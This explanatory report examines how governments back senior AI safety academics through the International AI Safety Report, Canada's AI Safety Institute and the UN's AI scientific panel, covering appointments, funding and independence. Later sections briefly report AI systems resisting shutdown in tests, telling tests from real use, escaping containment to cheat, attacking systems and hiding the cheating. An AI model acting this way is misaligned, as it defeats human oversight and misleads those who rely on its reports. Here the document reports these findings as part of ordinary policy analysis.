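# Government backing for senior academics in AI safety: the International AI Safety Report and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

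## The academics, the institutions and the question of who backs them

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control, and of how to prevent it. Since 2023, several governments have brought established professors into this work by giving them public posts or paying for their research. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which the Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The Report is a recurring review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as large language models and the agents that developers build on them. In Canada, the federal government launched a national AI safety institute in November 2024 and gave part of its research to CIFAR, a research organisation, which chose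 the professors Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot to lead that research.

A professor in such a post who leads AI safety work may have backing from the state, private donors or a university, and these sources overlap. Bengio and Régis work at the Université de Montréal and Papernot at the University of Toronto. Both universities are public, so their backing comes partly from government. Papernot also holds a fellowship from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and, according to the University of Toronto's *Nicolas Papernot*, still spends some of his time at Google DeepMind. Few senior people in the field have a single backer, so it helps to ask what each one supplies.

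### The professors

Bengio earned his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, did postdoctoral work at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. He became known for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, credits them with breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". By November 2026 he was the most cited living scientist in any field, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

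For most of that career he did not work on safety. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT changed his estimate. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. He came to believe, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He objected that he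 had never said so; he had described the strain of asking whether his research still matched his values.

Bengio judged himself more harshly in his October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He attributed his earlier calm to "motivated reasoning", saying he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. The essay urges researchers to quit the leading companies, so he had a reason to tell the story as a conversion. Still, the two accounts agree on what happened and in what order.

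Bengio already had standing, the authority to be heard by governments and the public as an expert, before the British government appointed him chair of the Report. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* dates the appointment to November 2023. He had testified before a US Senate subcommittee that July, and the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) lists at its head his professorship, his post at the Montréal institute Mila and his Turing Award. According to *Main titles and distinctions* on his website, he also held a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded post, from 2000 to 2019. The Canadian state had therefore backed his work on deep learning for two decades before anyone in government asked him about its dangers.

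Régis is a full professor of law at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila. She works on national and international AI regulation, with a special interest in health care, and has a certificate in clinical ethics as well as her law degrees. CIFAR's *Catherine Régis* also records that in 2022 she became co-chair of the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that then had 29 member states. The circle of Canadian academics who advise governments on AI is fairly small. Bengio led the same working group from 2020 to 2022, and both he and Régis contributed to the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI.

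Papernot works on the security and privacy of machine learning. According to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot*, he and his collaborators demonstrated the first practical "black-box" attacks on deep neural networks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the network and learns how to fool it only by sending it inputs and watching the outputs. He also helped develop PATE, a family of privacy methods that split sensitive data among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on the answer to each new question, and a "student" model is trained on the results after random noise is added to the vote count, so the student reveals very little about any one person's record. Papernot is an associate professor, and several of his prizes are for early-career researchers, so "senior" describes his role in Canadian AI safety better than his age.

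In December 2024 CIFAR named Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-directors of the Canadian institute's research program. They chair the council that sets its priorities and provide its scientific leadership, according to Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*. Both came to the subject by a different route from Bengio's. In the interview that Brooks published, Papernot said his group's work grew out of studying what AI algorithms get wrong, especially when someone is trying to break them, and Régis described a lawyer's habit of anticipating risks and finding ways to reduce them. Safety in this sense includes privacy and human rights as well as the loss of control that worries Bengio most.

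### The institutions

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies advanced AI systems and their risks. Many test models directly, for example to find out how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack. Britain founded one of the first, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It became the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it hosts the staff who organise the Report.

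The Canadian AI Safety Institute followed a year later, with a mandate to test models and fund research, the business news outlet The Logic reported at the launch. It was a founding member of an international network of such institutes, according to *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a page from ISED, the federal department for industry. It has no regulatory authority, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, so it cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model, but it can pay for research and inform ministers. The government's stated reasons for creating it were partly economic. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, told The Logic that people need to feel AI is safe before they will adopt it, and that adoption would raise productivity.

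The institute divides its research between CIFAR and the National Research Council, a federal research agency. CIFAR handles investigator-led research, in which academics propose the questions, and the council carries out projects that the government directs (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Régis and Papernot lead the CIFAR program.

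CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a Toronto charity, older and broader than this program, that brings researchers from different universities together around long-running topics. One of its programs, which Hinton first led and Bengio later co-directed, paid for some of the early work in deep learning. CIFAR also administers the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, federally funded research appointments for academics at or linked to the country's three national AI institutes. Canada had 143 of these chairs in June 2026, and the government planned to raise the number to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026). Bengio, Régis and Papernot each hold one. The governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec support CIFAR financially, as do foundations, companies and individual donors.

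Mila, in Montréal, is one of the three national institutes, with Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, where Papernot holds his chair. It grew out of the laboratory that Bengio started at the Université de Montréal in 1993 and is now an independent non-profit that brings together researchers from that university and McGill. Bengio remains its scientific advisor, while Hugo Larochelle has taken over as scientific director. Mila supplies some of the Report's staff and is a partner in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research.

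### Why the source of the money is in dispute

Much early AI safety work depended on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with each dollar. During the 2010s many of them concluded that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that few people were working on the problem, so they saw it as a good use of their donations. The largest such funder was Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025), whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics objected that a handful of like-minded donors had chosen the field's questions and, to some extent, its answers. The movement's reputation fell further in November 2022 with the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of one of its most prominent donors, Sam Bankman-Fried. Supporters of AI safety can therefore cite public money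 as a sign that the field is now independent of these donors. The argument has some merit, because ministers, unlike private donors, have to defend their spending in parliament. But public backing is weak evidence of where a field's ideas came from, and it often supplements private backing. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero, the non-profit laboratory Bengio launched in June 2025, started with US$30 million from donors. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it more than a year later.

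### Four things a government can give

"Government backing" is too vague a phrase to settle that dispute because it covers at least four things: a title and mandate, staff, research money, and computing power. An academic can have any one of these without the others.

A title and mandate is an official position with a defined job. As chair, Bengio leads a synthesis of existing research. The position does not fund new experiments, but it can affect what other people study. When the Canadian institute began, CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) named Bengio's review as the "initial roadmap" for the CIFAR program's priorities. The review, which Britain had commissioned, thus helped steer Canadian research money, although the chairmanship gave Bengio no budget in Canada.

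Staff are an easily overlooked part of government backing. The Report covers more research than one professor could read, and a secretariat within the UK AI Security Institute supports Bengio, as IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, notes in its account of the 2026 edition. He did not have to win a grant to hire these staff, but they work on the Report and do not run experiments for his laboratory.

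Research money can come without a public role in safety. From 2016 to 2023 Bengio was the lead applicant on a federal grant of C$93.6 million for work on deep learning and optimisation, which his website describes as the largest in his university's history. The grant made him powerful in Canadian AI but gave him no mandate to advise anyone on the dangers. Safety grants are much smaller. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the CIFAR program awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, its first year of grants. The earlier grant works out at roughly C$13 million a year, for a program at a single university. The comparison is a little unfair because the CIFAR program had just started, but it indicates how much public spending on AI safety would have to grow to match what Canada once spent on developing AI.

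Computing power means access to the specialised chips that researchers need to train large models or test them at scale. A government can provide it directly or pay someone else to provide it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) includes a plan for a public AI supercomputer. Time on such a machine would give a professor access to processors, but not a title or money for a research assistant. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero plans to build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two private data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. In that case, the Canadian and German governments supply the money, and LawZero decides how much to spend on chips and how much on salaries.

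## How the International AI Safety Report is commissioned and written

### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty nations agreed to develop an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver the report as its chair and supplied a secretariat, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

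Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. The IPCC spends years on each assessment, and delegates from member governments approve its summary line by line. Bengio, by contrast, had about six months to produce a first version, and no government has to approve what he publishes.

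The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of principles and procedures from February 2024, set out the original timetable for a single report in two instalments, due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The interim version came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The Logic called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and took its main message to be that AI was moving very fast in no clear direction. The full first report came out a few weeks late, on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

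Within months, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single yearly report could keep up with the field, and they began to issue shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first dealt with new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) dates it to 15 October 2025. The department's *Second key update* (2025) says the second came out on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

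The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, the date of the chair's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). India hosted the next summit later that month. All three main publications have appeared at or shortly before a summit, so their deadlines have depended more on the diplomatic calendar than on the pace of research. No third edition or further Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

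The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that capabilities had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, though unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. At least 700 million people used such systems every week. Evidence of harm had also grown, with criminals using AI for fraud and blackmail and state-linked attackers using it in cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary.

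### Who writes it and who comments

The 2026 edition reports drawing on more than 100 experts, but most of them could only advise or comment. The named writers, advisers and panel seats total 92, so the larger figure presumably includes some reviewers or secretariat staff. The writing team had 33 members besides Bengio. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who lists his affiliation as independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computing research. Three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 worked with them. They came mostly from universities, including Stanford, Oxford and MIT, and from research organisations such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None listed a frontier model developer as an employer.

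There were also 24 senior advisers, whom the chair selects. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both think people could lose control of AI, and people with other concerns, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts. Bengio evidently did not choose only people who agree with him, although the front matter does not show whose comments changed the text. Two further advisers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, helped him plan the edition between February and July 2025 and then stayed on as consultants.

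Governments choose the members of only one group, the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Accounts of the Report sometimes wrongly imply that governments also picked the writers. Mila's announcement of the first edition, for example, described 96 experts as "nominated by" 30 countries and three international organisations.

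A nominee need not be a scientist. More than half of the people named in the July 2025 membership list, part of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, worked for governments or international organisations. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, and Türkiye nominated an official responsible for European and foreign relations. The UK nominated Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversaw the commission. The United States nominated a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but the country is missing from the list in the 2026 edition. Besides reviewing the report, panel members are supposed to share and promote its findings in their own countries.

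About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies also commented on the 2026 edition. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so most of the leading Western developers saw a draft of a report that covers the dangers of their own products. The Alan Turing Institute, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI were among the civil society reviewers, and each also had someone on the writing team.

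A secretariat of 14 people ran the process, nine of them at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila.

### From draft to final text

Specialists in each subject read the early drafts. The writing team then produces a full draft, which goes to the panel, the senior advisers and the reviewers from companies and civil society for comment. The chair and the writing team consider all the comments and, as Bengio and colleagues put it, incorporate them "where appropriate".

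Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, the chair, Bengio, settles the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on content, including the wording. He presides over the panel, which meets at least twice for each report, and the secretariat collates its comments and coordinates the edits that follow. When members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat first seek consensus, and if that fails, he decides. Members then receive a near-final version. Any member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, but no government can remove text through its nominee.

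This is quicker than the IPCC's method, and the Report avoids the vague language that rival delegations can all agree on. But a great deal depends on the chair, whose views on catastrophic risk are strong and well known. The rules are meant to offset this by requiring reports to explain where and why experts disagree and to present the debate objectively. The chair is bound by this requirement too, but nobody has the power to enforce it against him.

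Officials wrote these rules for the first report and said they should be reviewed before any later one, but no revised version seems to be public. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page that officials last updated in July 2025, still referred readers to the 2024 text while the second edition was being prepared. A procurement notice from spring 2025, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), gives the chair much the same powers: he determines the final scope, selects the writers and senior advisers, and manages the drafting. The front matter of the 2026 edition says instead that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership, but it also gives Bengio "ultimate responsibility", so the difference probably matters only if he and the writers disagree.

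### The ban on recommendations

The 2024 rules also forbid policy recommendations, and the 2026 edition states that it makes none. The writers may describe what a safeguard does, how well it works and who uses it, but they may not say that a government should require it. For instance, they can report that most risk management is voluntary, but not say whether that is acceptable. Bengio argues for particular policies only outside the report, under his own name.

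The Report describes a problem for policymakers that it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Report does not say which danger is worse.

The ban on recommendations is diplomatically useful. China, India, the EU and Britain take very different approaches to regulating AI, and they would probably not all have sent nominees to review a document that recommended one. Still, the ban cannot make the text neutral. More than a third of the 2026 edition deals with managing risk, and choosing which safeguards to discuss at length is itself a judgement about what is worth trying. Ministers could reasonably read this material as advice. In his foreword, the Indian minister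 Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the Report "highlights practical approaches", among them "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

### Disputes over scope and method

The Report is most open to criticism for what it leaves out. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. For someone worried mainly about biased hiring tools or the power consumption of data centres, this was a step backwards, because those harms are already here and some of the frontier risks remain uncertain. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the change followed extensive consultation, that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would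 complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The UN panel's preliminary report, published five months later on 1 July 2026, gave that last argument some support. It covers seven broad domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). They include human rights, environmental implications, education and child safety, though copyright is not listed by name. Governments therefore still have an international review of most of the subjects that the Report gave up. On the largest risks, however, the two reviews are not fully independent. Bengio leads the Report and also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late to act on is very close to the Report's evidence dilemma.

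The idea that several bodies should share the work predates both editions. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin School's AI governance institute brought together experts to discuss international reviews of AI risk. One idea to emerge, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), was that no single institution or process could lead the effort to reach scientific agreement. Carnegie also pointed out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. Both points are reasons not to expect the Report to do for AI what the IPCC does for the climate.

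The pace of AI progress is a harder problem for a literature review. The 2026 edition reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Key Updates in 2025 were meant to reduce this problem, as were the later forecasts and scenarios for 2030, which drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts may stay useful longer than a list of current abilities, but the Key Updates addressed the problem more directly. None appears to have been published since the second edition, so governments are left with a picture from around the end of 2025.

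The evidence varies in quality. Because the field moves fast, the 2024 rules allow the writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, as long as it is of high quality and they acknowledge its limits. Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. The finding about cyberattacks, for example, relies on security analyses by AI companies. The writers have little choice, since outsiders mostly cannot see how people misuse the companies' products. The 2026 edition acknowledges gaps, including limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and similar crimes are.

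### What it costs

The British government has published some of the report's costs but apparently no total. It signed a £200,000 contract with Mila for the first report and its interim version, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The contract is dated 16 August 2024, three months after the interim version came out. For the second edition, the price rose to £720,000 under a contract due to run from June 2025 to the end of March 2026, according to DSIT's award notice. That money was to pay the technical specialists who write the content, as well as designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. If all of it had gone to the 33 members of the writing team, they would have received about £22,000 each.

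The two contracts total £920,000, excluding tax. The full cost also includes the nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the time of the panel members and senior advisers, most of whom are paid by other employers. Even if the full cost were several times that amount, it would be small for a document on which some 30 governments and international organisations advise.

It is unclear whether Bengio himself receives a fee. In December 2025 a parliamentarian asked DSIT for the pay, time commitment and end date of everyone who held a direct ministerial appointment there, a post that a minister fills without open competition. In his reply, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), the minister listed Bengio as chair for 26 days a year, with a term from 29 January 2025 to 31 March 2026. He said he would include remuneration but gave no figure for anyone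 on the list. Bengio's commitment amounts to about one day a fortnight, so the lead writers and the secretariat must do most of the daily work.

### How independent the Report is

Officials and companies comment on drafts of the report, and the writers sometimes change the text in response. The UK government's statement that "there was no industry or government influence over the content", made on its page about the first edition, therefore cannot be literally true. The published rules support a weaker claim, that no government or company could overrule the writers.

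Britain pays the writers through Mila, which also gives them some protection by keeping them off DSIT's own payroll. Both contracts went to Mila without competition. DSIT defended this in 2025 by saying that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" created a direct link no other supplier could offer. But a minister had also chosen Bengio as chair without a contest, and the money for his team then went to the institute Bengio founded. The writers are better protected from the British government than from their chair. Bengio also has an interest in the subject, since LawZero's appeal to funders depends on their taking the risks of AI seriously. The 2026 edition lists LawZero among his affiliations, in keeping with the rule that reports be transparent about contributors' interests.

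Britain has more opportunity to shape the Report through the secretariat. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute was a directorate inside the ministry, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Under the 2024 rules the secretariat advises the chair on whom to hire, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and suggests how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. An official there could change a chapter's emphasis without overruling any writer, by summarising one objection more forcefully than another. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the rules would not reveal it if it had, because they provide for publishing members' unresolved objections but not the full exchange of comments and edits.

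Administratively, the Report is a British government publication. The Crown owns the copyright, although the licence lets anyone reuse the text. The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has a DSIT research series number. Its press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, lists press contacts at both Mila and DSIT. The government has distanced itself slightly from the Report by moving it from the government's website to a separate one.

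When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later the Report, with most of its secretariat in that institute, dropped bias from its own scope. The timing suggests that the government may have influenced the change, but Bengio's explanation, that it helps the Report complement the UN panel, fits the facts at least as well. The 2026 edition also kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, which a government trying to turn the Report towards national security would have had little reason to want.

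Britain's strongest control over the Report is its power to decide whether there will be another one. The secretary of state extended Bengio's appointment so he could deliver the second edition, and both his term and Mila's contract were due to end on 31 March 2026. A chair who hopes for renewal has some reason to avoid embarrassing the minister who grants it, though Bengio, with his reputation and other posts, needs the job less than most people would. Britain has promised the other participating countries that it will provide the secretariat until they agree on a long-term international home. Neither a home nor a further extension for Bengio appears to have been announced. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.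 The Cabinet Office presumably also took over the promise to provide the secretariat and the decision on whether to pay for a third edition.

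## What the chairmanship gives Bengio and what it gives governments

Chairing the Report takes 26 days a year and brings no research budget, so Bengio gained mostly standing from it. How much he gained is debatable. The British government may have given him an authority that no professor has on his own, which led to later invitations. Or he may already have been among the best-known scientists in the field, and governments used his name to make a new kind of document credible. A similar post would do little for a researcher ministers have never heard of unless governments can create standing, rather than only draw on what a researcher already has.

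### Which came first

The order of events mostly supports the idea that governments borrowed Bengio's reputation. Before Britain appointed him to chair the Report in November 2023, he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, led an intergovernmental working group on responsible AI and signed the open letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had also testified about AI risk before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

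Bengio's two most prominent platforms since then, a UN scientific panel and the Security Council, both came in 2026. The chairmanship may have raised his profile, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that, because demand for well-known AI experts rose everywhere in those years. Geoffrey Hinton became at least as famous for his warnings without chairing a government review.

How other people introduce Bengio is better evidence. When he became co-chair of the UN panel, the UN's *FAQ* described him as a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-president of LawZero, founder of Mila and winner of the Turing Award, but did not mention the Report. An AFP interview from September 2026, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), also left it out and identified him by his university, the prize and LawZero. Even the press release for the 2026 edition, distributed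 by PR Newswire, called him "Turing Award-winner Yoshua Bengio" when it named him as chair. If his authority came mainly from the chairmanship, the people who invite and quote him would presumably mention it more often.

Short biographies are not conclusive, though, because they list what general readers will recognise, and few general readers have heard of the Report. The 40 specialists on the UN panel, including Bengio himself, elected him, and many of them must have known that he had already run an international review. Very few scientists have managed a text on which the nominees of some 30 governments comment, and he could only have learned to do it in a post like the Report's chairmanship. There appears to be no public account of why the panel's members chose him, so how much that experience influenced them is a guess.

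The prize and the chairmanship probably helped Bengio in different ways. The prize made people listen to his own opinions, and as chair he could also present findings that dozens of researchers had drafted and governments' nominees had read. When he testified to the Senate in July 2023, he was one eminent professor, and a senator could counter him by calling another. Senators would find it harder to dismiss him that way as chair, as long as he keeps to the report's text. Governments did give him this standing, but it depends more on the report than on him, and he loses it whenever he says something the report does not support.

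Governments gained a lot in return. Britain turned a single summit into a recurring publication with a famous scientist's name on the cover. Ministers elsewhere can circulate unwelcome findings without having to defend them as their own policy. Governments can also get expertise from the Report with little effort. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body that Bengio now co-chairs. Such a country can nominate one person to the Report's advisory panel and receive a review it could not have produced itself.

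### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call in the autumn of 2025. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the applications. He then recommended a list of 40 people, giving weight to expertise, geography, gender and nominations from member states. The General Assembly approved the list as a whole in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

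This method is more open than the one Britain used to appoint Bengio, but it is political too. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. A panel that has to represent every region will sometimes include people whose independence other governments doubt.

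On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

Panel members receive no pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The General Assembly told the secretary-general to find staff for the panel within existing resources, and it encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that the UN publishes them. In its report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, for money and help in kind, but gives no amounts. The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund is also raising money for the panel. Donors had committed US$8.6 million to the fund by March 2026, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future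 for All* (2026). The panel can expect only part of that sum, which covers all the fund's work since 2023, including projects on digital public infrastructure and open-source software.

The panel worked quickly, holding a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in about three months. Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. Their preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, with figures only up to May. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

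According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. It wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also covered harms that have little to do with loss of control, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. The panel linked such chatbots to severe mental health incidents and some deaths.

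Much of the text is about inequality between countries. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption is far lower in poorer countries. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The panel worried that this concentration could weaken democratic accountability and leave most states dependent on systems they cannot build or inspect. It also covered benefits, including AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and tools that help radiologists detect breast cancer earlier.

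The panel has a broad mandate, which covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, but only outside the military domain. The Report concentrates on general-purpose AI and, since 2026, on emerging risks. The panel also has a fixed audience. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Report has no comparable forum and depends on whichever country is hosting the next summit.

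Neither the Report nor the UN panel may recommend policies. Bengio has much less control over the panel. He selects the Report's writers and settles their disagreements, but he did not choose his colleagues on the panel and shares the chair with someone from a different profession. The panel's text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. UN officials help with logistics and drafting but do not review or approve the findings. The panel depends less than the Report on any single government. Its members' terms run to February 2029, whereas Britain alone can decide whether to pay for another edition of the Report. However, the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a wider review in 2027.

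### The Security Council speech

Bengio's address to the UN Security Council had a different purpose. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the text he posted on 23 September 2026, he told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat". He said that AI agents built by leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He was presumably referring, at least in part, to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

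He then said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. He also called for compulsory liability insurance, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, arguing that the race is the result of their own choices.

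None of these proposals could have appeared in the Report or in the UN panel's assessment. Bengio mentioned neither in the speech, so the speech is weak evidence that either post earned him the invitation. The panel's work would have fit awkwardly at the Security Council anyway, since the Council deals with international peace and security and the panel's mandate excludes military AI. He seems to have spoken as a well-known scientist with a program of his own. A government that had relied on his reputation to support a neutral review could not stop him from using that reputation for other purposes.

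### How governments have used the Report

Governments have publicised the Report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, for example, has a page on the 2026 edition that names the country's representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and lists the Australian organisations that contributed, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy. The page helps officials and researchers find the evidence, but it does not show that the Australian government acted on it.

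The same caution applies to mentions in laws, summit declarations and official guidance. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the Report and thought it respectable enough to name, but they may have already made their decision and looked for an authority to support it. Better evidence would be a draft rule that changed after an edition came out, or a minister's written reasons that relied on one of its findings.

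The clearest practical use of Bengio's review may be in Canada, where CIFAR planned to take it as the starting point for its safety program's priorities. But it is unclear which grants, if any, would have gone elsewhere without it. Bengio had also worked with CIFAR for many years, so the program's planners could have asked him for his views.

The UN panel's preliminary report also cites the 2026 edition and adopts the evidence dilemma by name. Ressa described the dilemma to reporters as the central tension in the panel's work. The panel has brought an idea from a British-commissioned review to every UN member state, but because Bengio leads both the panel and the review, this is weak evidence that others have accepted the idea independently.

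The Report's influence is unusually hard to trace because it is barred from making recommendations. Anyone can count how many of an official inquiry's recommendations a government accepted, but the Report gives governments nothing to accept or reject. Bengio told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that he did not expect treaties to emerge from the summit in India and that coordination between countries can be informal. If the Report works by changing what officials worry about, it may have had effects that no document records. That is plausible, but its supporters could make the same claim even if it had no effect.

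### The absence of the United States

The United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. This is probably why the advisory panel's list no longer includes a US nominee.

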